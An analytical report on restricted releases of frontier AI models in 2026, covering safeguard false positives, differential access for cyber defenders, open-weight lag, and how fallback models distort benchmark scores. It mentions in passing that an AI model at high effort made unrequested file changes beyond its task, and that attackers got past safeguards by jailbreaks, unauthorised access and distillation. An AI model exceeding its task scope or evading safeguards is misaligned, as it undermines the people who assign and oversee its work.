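Professionals excluded by the public model's safeguards can apply for a less restricted model, but many could not do so at first. On 9 June Anthropic wrote that some biomedical researchers would be able to join an access programme "in the coming weeks". Twelve weeks later it had enrolled only the first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations. Applications had opened more widely by November. For most of that period, biologists outside the first group used Opus, even if their work was harmless and their credentials were good.

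Safeguards can also change after a business has built a product on the model, as happened with Anthropic's July classifier. Geeky Gadgets' *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* reports that the model's score on a benchmark called Apex Sway fell by about 10 points after its return. This is weak evidence, because the article relays another commentator's account and gives few details of the test, but the drop is consistent with the rise in false positives that Anthropic had admitted.

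Measures against distillation can also break working software. From September, new API accounts could no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation while keeping Claude's previous reasoning, because distillers had used this to extract the reasoning. Anthropic said the rule would eventually apply to everyone and would affect a small number of customers' integrations, and it extended the rule to all API accounts with Fable 5.2. Customers that had edited conversations this way for innocent reasons had to rewrite their code.

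Companies can respond by spreading their work over several developers' models. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. He has an interest in saying so, since customers who use several models need a router. Adding a second supplier does raise a company's costs, because it has to test both models and keep both integrations working.

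### Whether broad blocking bought an earlier release

Anthropic's defence is that refining the biology safeguards first would have made everyone wait weeks or months for Fable 5. The dates support this, since Anthropic launched the model on 9 June and introduced the better biology classifier 59 days later, on 7 August. The government suspended the model for about 18 of those days, so early release gave the public roughly six extra weeks with it. Programmers and analysts who were never blocked clearly benefited. Most biologists lost little by the early release, because they would have been using Opus in June and July either way. The refinement might also have taken longer without a launch, since Anthropic said it would use stored customer traffic to find and reduce false positives.

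The argument is weaker if delay was not the only alternative. By April, Anthropic had a model of this class and knew it wanted to sell one to the public. But it doubled its safeguards staff only in the month before the June launch, by moving people from other teams. If it had moved them in April, it might have released Fable on the same day with narrower blocks. Some of the mistakes also look easy to prevent. Testing with school biology questions should have revealed the block on "What is protein?" before any customer encountered it.

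The remaining restrictions are now deliberate limits on dual-use work, not a result of an early launch. By November, Anthropic had had five months to refine the classifiers, and Fable 5.2 still blocked penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. A more precise classifier would enforce these limits more strictly. Researchers whose work is blocked have to rely on the access programmes, so a slow review or a rejection is a bigger obstacle for them than false positives.

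## Whether restriction gives defenders a useful head start

The main argument for restricting a cyber model is that doing so gives defenders time. This depends on three premises: the model's abilities are useful to defenders, attackers cannot soon get similar abilities elsewhere, and defenders can fix the vulnerabilities they find before attackers catch up. If any of these is false, users put up with the restriction and get little protection in return.

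*Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) set out this strategy, which it called differential access, ten months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The aim is to shape access to AI cyber abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. A summary by IAPS, the think tank behind the work, recommends open access and active promotion for lower-risk abilities, and controlled distribution that puts certain defenders first for medium-risk ones. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* adds that attackers may otherwise adopt the new tools faster than defenders. Differential access therefore also requires getting the model to defenders and helping them use it.

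### What defenders gain

Glasswing partners reported thousands of flaws, but they might have found many of these with public models, so a comparison with firms outside the project is more informative. *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, summarizes a paper that compared 13 American firms in the project with 267 Chinese technology firms, which cannot join. The 13 firms disclosed about 120% more flaws, an increase of roughly 36 a month per firm from a starting level of 29. Their own security staff found eight times as many flaws as before, up from about 4 a month to 32.

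Chinese firms are a poor comparison group because they differ from the partners in many other ways. Against 26 large firms from outside China, the gain shrank to about 40%. This estimate is probably better, but it may still be too high because Anthropic chose the participants. The paper counted only disclosed flaws, so it does not show how many attacks the project prevented. Other companies may have benefited too, because independent bug hunters who had worked on the 13 firms' code moved to other companies' software.

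### The 32-step network attack

AISI measures attacking ability with The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, ending in a full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The April results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the May results from its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the July result from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI published with its American counterpart, CAISI.

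| Reported (2026) | Model | Who could use it | Attempts finished | Safeguards in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Chosen organisations | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Chosen organisations | 6 of 10 | Not stated |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The public | 3 of 10 | Not stated |
| July | Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI | The public, with open weights to follow | 1 of 10 | The model's own, which did not stop it |

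In the July assessment, the testers switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models they compared with Kimi K3. The versions on sale keep these safeguards. If AISI tested GPT-5.5 in the same way in May, its result applies to attackers who get past OpenAI's classifiers, not to every customer.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, a few weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. From then on, an attacker who could defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards had a model that completed the network attack as often as the April version of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was weaker at writing exploits, scoring 40.7 on ExploitBench against 57.2 for Mythos Preview, according to Mediafax's summary. Limiting who could use Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders only a short lead on network attacks, and after GPT-5.5's release that lead depended on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

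The Last Ones is also an easy target. It has no active defenders or defensive tools, a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and AISI deliberately left a route through it. AISI's harder network, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

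The attack also quickly became cheaper and faster. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports medians of $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, and $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about eleven weeks later. Zero Energy still had no human defenders, AISI had turned off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and a router mistake gave the models an easier start than intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

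### How far behind open-weight models are

The head start ends once an open-weight model has the same ability, because its developer cannot control who uses it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare.

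To get the estimate, AISI found the closed model that performed most like each open-weight one and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI also judged the two models' cyber abilities to be similar. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The seven-month gap is more relevant to complete attacks, but AISI considers it weaker evidence because AISI has only a few simulated networks.

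Both open-weight models cost less to run than the Opus models they were paired with. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker can use such savings to make more attempts or attack more targets.

AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how quickly open-weight models would match Mythos Preview, which was a much larger advance than earlier models. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Kimi K3's developer planned to publish its weights by 27 July, less than four months after Mythos Preview was announced. But K3 completed an average of only 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview in April. It also built no complete exploits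 in ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in about 20.

The next large gain came in August with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai was delaying the release of the model's weights for two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives Z.ai's own result of 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. GLM-5.3's score is close to the 57.2 that Mythos Preview got in CAISI's test. If the two tests are comparable, an open-weight model nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits within about five months.

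Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, combines several tests into one index and puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. These newer figures suggest that AISI's range still holds after the advance in April. If that range also holds for Zero Energy, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra there between January and April 2027.

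The gap between open and frontier models depends on the task. The evaluation firm Vals AI had models try to break into two simulated company networks. According to Mediafax, citing WIRED, an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73% of the objectives, and GPT-6 Sol with Daybreak access met 81%. DeepSeek cost about $2 to $3 per attempt, while GPT-6 Sol cost $17 to $46. But the security firm Hacktron found a much larger gap in advanced exploit work. In its *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, frontier models adapted a difficult exploit to a new target in hours, while the open models it tested failed.

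### How long repairs take

A lead of four to seven months is useful only if patches reach people's computers within that time. Maintainers took two weeks on average to write a patch for a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found. Users then had to wait for a new release that included it. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* found that patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine took a median of 19 days to be released. Anthropic called this fast, because organisations typically take "many weeks or months" to patch business software.

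Assuming installation takes three months, which falls within Anthropic's vague range, the whole process lasts about four months. Defenders could then fix a flaw found in the first weeks before a comparable open-weight model appeared, but probably not one found in the fourth month. Developers keep releasing stronger models, and each one gives defenders with early access a new lead but also more repairs to finish.

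The number of fixes is already straining the people who install them. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, after nearly 1,000 in September, which was about ten times the normal monthly number. Microsoft attributes the increase to AI. Administrators can start with the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and by October the US government's list of these included only 26 Microsoft flaws from that year. But a flaw is listed only after someone has exploited it, so administrators who wait for the listing lose the head start.

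Even a long interval between a fix and an attack may not be enough to protect users. Plex, which makes media server software, fixed four flaws in early August. Attackers were still using them in October to install cryptocurrency miners and other malware, according to Hacktron.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that, by common estimates, runs about 70% of websites. In early August the security company Calif found two serious flaws in it and built working exploits for them. Calif used both human expertise and frontier AI tools from an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. Researchers had already noticed some of the underlying weaknesses but thought them too complex to exploit. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, citing WIRED, reports that OpenAI and the Google-owned firm Wiz later found the flaws independently.

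PHP's developers released a fix on 21 October, about eleven weeks after Calif's discovery. Amazon had recorded the first known attack attempt four days earlier, so the defenders who found the flaws had a head start of about ten weeks. Most website owners got none of that time because they could not install a fix until it existed, and Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that details of the exploit leaked well before then. But the internet company Cloudflare gave its customers, including those on its free plan, firewall protections about nine hours before the public announcement.

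Cloudflare's chief executive said attempts then rose from tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes to millions. The British government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution. Confirmed damage was much smaller. One campaign took control of 24 firewalls whose management software ran PHP. Wiz saw no successful attack in its data. The investigators found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' systems but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

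A few weeks before these attacks, Nathan Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. He thought GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and that more than a month of open access had produced little visible harm. He largely stood by this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) but admitted he was nervous about it.

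Lambert is right that an exploit is only one step in an attack. In his example, an exploit that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 could take files from a Firefox user's computer only if the user visited a malicious website. His evidence of limited harm in September is less convincing, because defenders had already spent almost five months using Mythos Preview and other models to repair flaws when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. The limited harm could mean that the danger was always small, or that those repairs had removed some of the easiest targets.

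### How access leaks

Some attackers do not have to wait for an open-weight model. They can access a restricted model without permission, as a small group did with Mythos Preview in April, or find a jailbreak, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. They can also steal a customer's login, which is more valuable if the account has looser safeguards.

Leaks of this kind give access to a limited number of people, and the developer can close the account or block the technique. Distillation could be much worse, because someone can publish the copied abilities in an open-weight model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. Both American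 models were on general sale, so limiting Mythos to chosen organisations would not have prevented any distillation from them.

AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months already reflects any distillation that occurred, because AISI measured the models as they were released. Subtracting more time for distillation would count it twice. Unauthorised access to a hosted model, however, can shorten the lead for particular attackers without changing the estimate.

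The findings can leak too. Amazon could not tell how the first PHP attacker had obtained details of the exploit before the announcement. Someone with a leaked exploit does not need the restricted model, so a developer that shares its model with hundreds of organisations has to trust them to keep the flaws they find secret and their accounts secure.

### Who gets the benefit

Restriction also affects which defenders benefit. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies as a new centre of power because they help decide who gets the strongest tools. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo, the security chief at Aisle, argues that limiting access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. *The dual use gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that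 small organisations, open-source maintainers, local governments and individuals may lack the tools or staff to use defensive AI, even if it improves faster than offensive AI.

Small organisations get much of the protection indirectly. A small clinic that uses Windows gets Microsoft's repairs without using an AI model itself, and Microsoft has extended free updates for Windows 10 to October 2027. But Microsoft won't repair the clinic's own booking system, a badly configured server or an abandoned program the clinic still relies on. Each organisation has to fix such weaknesses itself, while an attacker with a cheap model can search for them across thousands of small organisations.

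Developers have tried to reach some of these defenders directly. Anthropic offered Glasswing participants free credits and donated money to open-source groups. In October, its researchers said they had used formal verification, which checks code by mathematical proof, on more than 100 open-source libraries and found bugs that years of testing had missed. Business customers can use Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Security. *Scaling Verified AI Access for Cyber Defenders*, a summary of an OpenAI post, lists OpenAI's grants, open-source contributions and Codex Security tool.

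Like Glasswing's reports to maintainers, these programmes help only where somebody has time to act on the results. Volunteers did much of the work of patching PHP. The flaws affected versions from the past decade, but the fixes of 21 October covered only four recent release lines, so people such as the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý helped supply updates for older ones. Similarly, a company without programmers may be unable to repair the flaws that a scanning product finds.

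The researchers who coined the term "differential access" made much the same criticism in Lawfare, writing that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered "a concrete strategy for turning model access into defensive capacity" for the organisations that need it most. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* argues that government is best placed to help with deployment, and that federal agencies and critical infrastructure seemed less involved in the first programmes. Anthropic partly addressed this in June by adding power, water and healthcare organisations to Glasswing.

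Individual researchers have more options than they did in April. Since October they have been able to apply to use Mythos for defensive work, although OpenAI normally loosens safeguards for them only on older models. They can also use open-weight models without anyone's approval. SC Media describes a test by the security firm Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 was slightly better than Claude at finding one common kind of access-control flaw, at about 17 cents per flaw found. Open-weight releases therefore end large firms' head start but give excluded defenders a useful tool. This may be a good exchange for finding ordinary flaws, but Semgrep's Drew Dennison stressed that no open-weight model was then close to Mythos at writing reliable exploits.

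### Why biology is different

A lead of four to seven months would rarely be long enough to prepare for a new pathogen. It may need a new vaccine or drug, which has to be designed, tested in people, manufactured and given to patients, whereas a software company can write a repair once and send it to millions of computers. Warning people about a dangerous design could also teach attackers how to make it, and no vendor could fix the weakness before the warning went out.

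In biology, restriction therefore makes more sense as a way to keep dangerous help from attackers for as long as possible than as a head start for defenders. Slower defences are a reason to restrict access for longer, but a developer cannot make its competitors do the same. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it was compared with. AISI tested another possible safeguard, removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models, and found that it was effective but that further training could undo it.

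Restriction is more useful in biology than in cybersecurity because attackers face more physical obstacles. An attacker can use a working exploit almost at once, but to make a virus from a design he still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. Denying him a capable model makes each of these harder to obtain. Governments can also use the extra time for measures that work against many diseases, such as better ventilation, stocks of masks and monitoring for outbreaks.

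These measures do not require access to a restricted model, but research on vaccines and treatments may benefit greatly from it. A broad block on biology-related use can therefore delay defences as well as attacks, which makes access for vetted researchers especially important in biology.

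## Whether a restricted or hard-to-use model still counts as the frontier

People who write about AI use "the frontier" to mean the leading edge of what models can do. Restricted release has given the term three meanings: the most capable model known to exist, the most capable model the public can use, and the model that gets the most work done for its users. One model can be all three when the best model is on general sale at a price people will pay, but in 2026 that was often not the case.

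In the last week of July, three of Anthropic's models each had a claim to being the frontier. Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, but only approved organisations could use it. Opus 5, released on 24 July, was on general sale, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* called it the most capable model available, partly because it scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Businesses spent more that month on the older Opus 4.8 than on any other Anthropic model, according to figures from the payments company Ramp that Willison (2026) relayed.

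Opus 4.8 had also been the public frontier six weeks earlier. When Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its index on 16 June, Fable 5 led with 60 points, but the US government's order had made it unavailable. Opus 4.8 was the best model people could use, with 56 points.

The first two meanings differ only in the fields that safeguards cover. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so Fable is as capable as Mythos for someone writing a report or an ordinary program, but not for someone writing exploits. The first meaning also depends on what developers disclose. The public learned from a newspaper that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and other laboratories may have strong models that nobody outside has heard of.

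### How scorekeepers treat restricted models

Testers can rank only the models they can run. The research organisations METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. METR also tested Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic reported that METR's findings agreed with its own view that the model posed a low risk of automating AI research. Some outside groups can therefore still test a restricted model, but the developer chooses which ones.

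Epoch's best-known measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability from the same set of results. The method can compare models tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough of the benchmarks overlap. Mythos Preview is missing from the index's list of record holders, most likely because few outsiders could run the usual benchmarks on a model they could not buy.

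Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* ranks Mythos Preview on a separate index that combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, and concludes that the model was a major advance in building exploits. Anthropic also keeps its own version of Epoch's general index, covering about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few of those benchmarks overlap with Epoch's, so a score from Anthropic's version can't be added to Epoch's public chart.

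Leaving out a restricted model distorts the trend in AI progress. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay that counted Mythos Preview, argued that Anthropic seemed to have made half a year's normal progress in two months. A chart of public models would have shown any such gain in June, when Fable 5 went on sale, instead of in April. June is the right date for studying what customers could buy, but it is two months too late for studying how fast AI is improving.

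The organisations that rank commercial models face another problem. When a safeguard blocks a request, the work goes to a fallback model, so they are partly ranking a different model. Each organisation handled this differently.

| Scorer | What it scored | Treatment of blocked tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | Counted the fallback's answer |
| Vals AI | Fable 5 | Published one score with the fallback and one with refusals as failures |
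| Agents' Last Exam | Fable 5 | Scored diverted tasks separately, then gave a combined figure |
| ARC Prize | Did not run its verified tests on Fable 5 in June | None, because it objected to Anthropic keeping its private questions |
| Anthropic | Fable with safeguards on, or Mythos | Usually counted the fallback's answer, but gave zero on AutomationBench |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities | Loosened the safeguards, so fewer blocks occurred |

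A model's rank can depend heavily on how its refusals are scored. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 came second on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, when Vals AI counted the fallback's answers, and 94th when it counted refusals as failures. Missing scores can also mislead. In July, Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models have to learn unfamiliar games. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* calls this almost four times the next-best result, GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. But Fable 5 apparently had no verified score, so the result doesn't show how Opus 5 compares with it.

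Anthropic decides test by test whether to report results for Mythos or Fable. For the 5.1 models, it used Fable for Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions, and Mythos for a test of research mathematics. Its November comparison puts results for both in one column headed "Fable 5.2". Most rows show results for Fable, the product on general sale, with its safeguards on. The cybersecurity and protein-design rows show results for Mythos 5.2 and are marked with small labels. A customer who misses these labels could expect abilities that Fable will not provide.

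In one of those rows, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scored 61%. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that the two laboratories' scores come from different tasks, so the 15-point difference does not show that Anthropic's restricted model is better than OpenAI's.

OpenAI said its September cyber results for Astra reflected Daybreak Blue access, "not the default production configuration". Testing with that access was the right way to judge how dangerous Astra was, but it made the charts a poor guide for buyers, because customers with Blue alone still could not get those settings on Astra at the end of November.

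### How fallback changes a score

A weighted average shows how a safeguarded model gets its score. Let b be the share of tasks that the safeguards block, F the full model's score on the tasks they do not block, and G the fallback's score on the blocked tasks:

public score = (1 − b) × F + b × G

If a scorer counts every block as a failure, G is zero, so Vals AI's two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond separate the two terms. Fable scored 55.56% without the fallback, which is the first term, and Opus 4.8 supplied the other 37.6 points of the 93.18% total. The weaker model therefore gave about two-fifths of the correct answers that put Fable in second place.

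The effect almost disappears on a broader test. Artificial Analysis reported that Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Intelligence Index at launch, about 3.5 points more than Opus 4.8. About 8% of tasks went to the fallback. If those tasks were of average difficulty, the full model would have scored about 65.2, which means the safeguards lowered its score by about 0.3 points.

The blocked share also varies by test, even for the same model in the same month. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back on 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, which covers professional work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports 9% on Humanity's Last Exam. With Fable 5.1, the fallback produced about 4% of the output tokens across the whole index. Because this is a share of tokens and the earlier figures are shares of tasks, it doesn't show that blocks became half as common.

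The choice of unit matters most in long tasks. ProgramBench asks an agent to rebuild a program from its compiled file and documentation. In Anthropic's multi-agent tests, the fallback completed at least one turn in 72% of Fable 5.1's runs, but under 1% of all turns. In single-agent tests, Fable 5.1 scored 87.6% and the fallback, Opus 5, scored 85.4%. If the multi-agent scores were the same, the formula would put the full model's score at about 87.6% when b is the share of turns (taken as 1%), and about 93% when b is the share of runs (72%). Neither estimate is quite right, because a run in which the fallback wrote one turn in a hundred is neither purely the full model's work nor purely the fallback's.

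### The gap between Fable and Mythos

Anthropic published scores for both versions of its September model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 programming and engineering tasks that an AI agent completes through a command line. Mythos 5.1 solved 60.9% of the tasks and Fable 5.1 solved 55.8%. Anthropic did not report how many of Fable's runs switched to a fallback, but the formula shows what the 5.1-point gap implies.

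The full model's overall score has the same first term as the public score, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the blocked tasks:

gap = b × (full model's score on blocked tasks − fallback's score on blocked tasks)

To estimate the share of runs that were blocked, we have to assume that the safeguards are the only difference between the two sets of runs, that chance played no part, and that each run was either fully blocked or not blocked at all. We also have to assume that Mythos would score 60.9% on the blocked runs, as it did on the whole test. The estimate then depends on how well the fallback did.

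| Fallback's score on blocked runs | Share of runs blocked |
|---|---|
| 0%, as if every block ended in failure | 8.4% |
| 36.5% | 20.9% |
| 52.3%, Opus 5's score on the whole test | 59.3% |

The middle row uses the fallback rate measured for an earlier model, Fable 5. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's runs on an older version of Terminal-Bench hit a refusal and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. If Fable 5.1 had the same rate, the fallback model must have solved about 36.5% of the runs it took over, well below Opus 5's usual score.

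The last row is hard to believe because it would require blocks in nearly three-fifths of runs, even though Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. A block therefore probably lowers a run's score by more than the difference between the two models' averages. The fallback may have been Opus 4.8, which is weaker than Opus 5, or it may have struggled with work that another model had half finished. The safeguards may also have blocked mainly the tasks on which the full model has its biggest advantage, which is plausible because Terminal-Bench 4.0 includes computational biology.

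The assumption about chance is the weakest. Anthropic gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each score. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the true gap could be anywhere from almost zero to about ten points. The predecessors of the 5.1 models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, scored 45% and 42%, a smaller gap in the same direction, which makes it less likely that the whole difference is noise.

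The gap was much smaller in November on another test, Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 tasks from scientific research. Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Opus 5, which takes Fable 5.2's blocked biology requests, had scored only 29.0% on the test in September, so a good fallback can't explain the small gap. Under the same assumptions as before, a gap of 0.7 points would mean that Fable 5.2's safeguards blocked about 1.5% of runs. The share could be higher if some of the blocked runs were on tasks that Mythos 5.2 would have failed too.

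The two results support the conclusion that Fable 5.2 did nearly all the scientific work in this test that Mythos could do. They don't show that Anthropic reduced the score lost to its safeguards from 5.1 points to 0.7, because they come from different models and different tests. The science test is also noisier, with standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for the models Anthropic tested in September.

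### When an easier model overtakes the flagship

Anthropic sells Opus as a cheaper tier below Fable. It wrote in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that the new model came close to Fable 5's intelligence at half the price, but Opus 5 outscored Fable 5 in several tests. On GDPval-AA v2, Opus 5 had an Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons, of 1,824 against Fable 5's 1,723. It also led on AutomationBench and on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it scored 52.3% to Fable 5's 42.0%.

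Safeguards explain only about three points of Opus 5's ten-point lead over Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench, since Mythos 5, which had looser safeguards than Fable 5, still scored only 45%. The other seven points probably reflect newer training, as Anthropic released Opus 5 six weeks later.

Opus 5 was slightly behind Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam and scored 59.8% to Fable 5's 63.3% on HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical work. The Decoder also reported that Opus 5 had a hallucination rate of 50%, because it tended to answer even when uncertain. For someone who can't check the answers, that rate could outweigh a small lead on an index.

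Fable's price disadvantage was smaller per task than per token. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 5, but only about a third more per task on the Intelligence Index ($3.14 against $2.34), according to Artificial Analysis. Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task at maximum effort because it produced about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5. At the next-lower effort setting, it scored 65 for $2.72 per task, two points above Opus 5's 63 for about 16% more money.

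The effect of speed is harder to measure. Fable 5.1 may have kept users waiting longer than Fable 5, because 1.7 times as many tokens take 1.7 times as long to generate at the same speed. Anthropic sells a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, so it evidently expects some customers to pay for speed. Neither fact shows how many people chose Opus because Fable was slow.

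Anthropic also did not apply Fable's 30-day data-retention rule to Opus 5, which removed a restriction that no benchmark measures. In *Claude Opus 5*, a discussion thread on the launch, one user thought this mattered more than the model's performance. A bank whose rules forbid such storage could not use Fable 5 at all.

Fable 5 is a good example of a capable, expensive model that quickly lost the top ranking. It led the Intelligence Index from its launch until Opus 5 passed it on 24 July, but because of the suspension, people could use it for only about 26 days of that time.

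The lead then kept changing. Fable 5.1 took first place on the index on 1 September, with 66 points to Opus 5's 63. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* called it the most capable public model "by a healthy margin", although Artificial Analysis found it effectively tied with Opus 5 on both of its office-work tests. Before the end of the month, Opus 5.5 had put the cheaper tier back in the lead.

The restricted model, Mythos 5.1, lost its lead in the same way. Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off beat it on all three restricted-field tests that Anthropic listed for both models.

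| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Rediscovering known software flaws | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

From late September until Mythos 5.2 arrived in November, Anthropic's strongest released model in these tests was therefore one it also sold to the public, with safeguards. The decision to restrict a model reflects the developer's view of it at launch, and a restricted model may not still be the strongest a few weeks later.

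More ability can make a model less useful for a particular job. On FrontierCode, a test in which agents repair real software projects, graders fail any solution that changes files outside the task. Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort. At higher effort it solved more of the problems but also made small changes nobody had requested, and its overall score fell. Someone maintaining a large project might reject those changes too.

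### What businesses spent their money on

Spending is an imperfect measure of the third meaning of the frontier, but it shows which models customers choose to pay for. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* looked at a month of business use after Fable 5's return. Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending there. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, accounted for 25% of the tokens they bought from OpenAI and 23% of the spending.

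These shares imply that a Fable token cost businesses about twice as much as the average token from Anthropic's other models, while a Sol token cost slightly less than the average from OpenAI's other models. Anthropic's customers therefore had a strong reason to avoid its best model on price, and OpenAI's customers had little reason to avoid theirs. Even so, Fable 5 brought in about 75% as much money as Sol in July, despite having just returned from a suspension.

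Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that Fable had reached the upper limit of what businesses would pay for better performance. He may be right, but Ramp's data can't distinguish companies that found Fable too expensive from those that avoided it for other reasons. In July, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology requests, required data storage that some firms could not accept, and had recently become unavailable with a few hours' notice. Some companies may also have chosen Opus 5 once it arrived for the last week of the month.

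Fable 5's share is lower in Willison's list, at 8.0% of July spending on Anthropic, compared with 28.0% for Opus 4.8. But the ten models he lists account for only 63% of that spending, presumably because Ramp could not assign the rest to a model. Fable 5's share of the assigned spending is about 12.7%, close to Ramp's 11.4%. Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026) also gave 11%, two months after the model's release. Ramp warned that its sample for the 11.4% leaned towards technology companies, so the share among all businesses was probably lower.

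Later data give clearer evidence that cost influenced which models businesses used. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, businesses described making a cheaper model the company-wide default because it performed well enough. The combined token share of Opus, Fable and Sol had fallen from an August peak of 53% to 45%, and cheaper models such as Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.6 Terra were driving the growth in volume. These choices affected Opus and Sol as well as Fable, so Fable's safeguards can't be the main reason for them.

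However, a small share of tokens may account for a large share of the valuable work. A firm might use Sonnet to sort a million emails and Fable to find the fault that stopped a factory. Ramp's data would show mostly Sonnet. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 21.3%. If a customer's projects resemble those, Fable could be the cheaper choice even at a much higher price, because a failed attempt saves no work.

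### Which frontier to count

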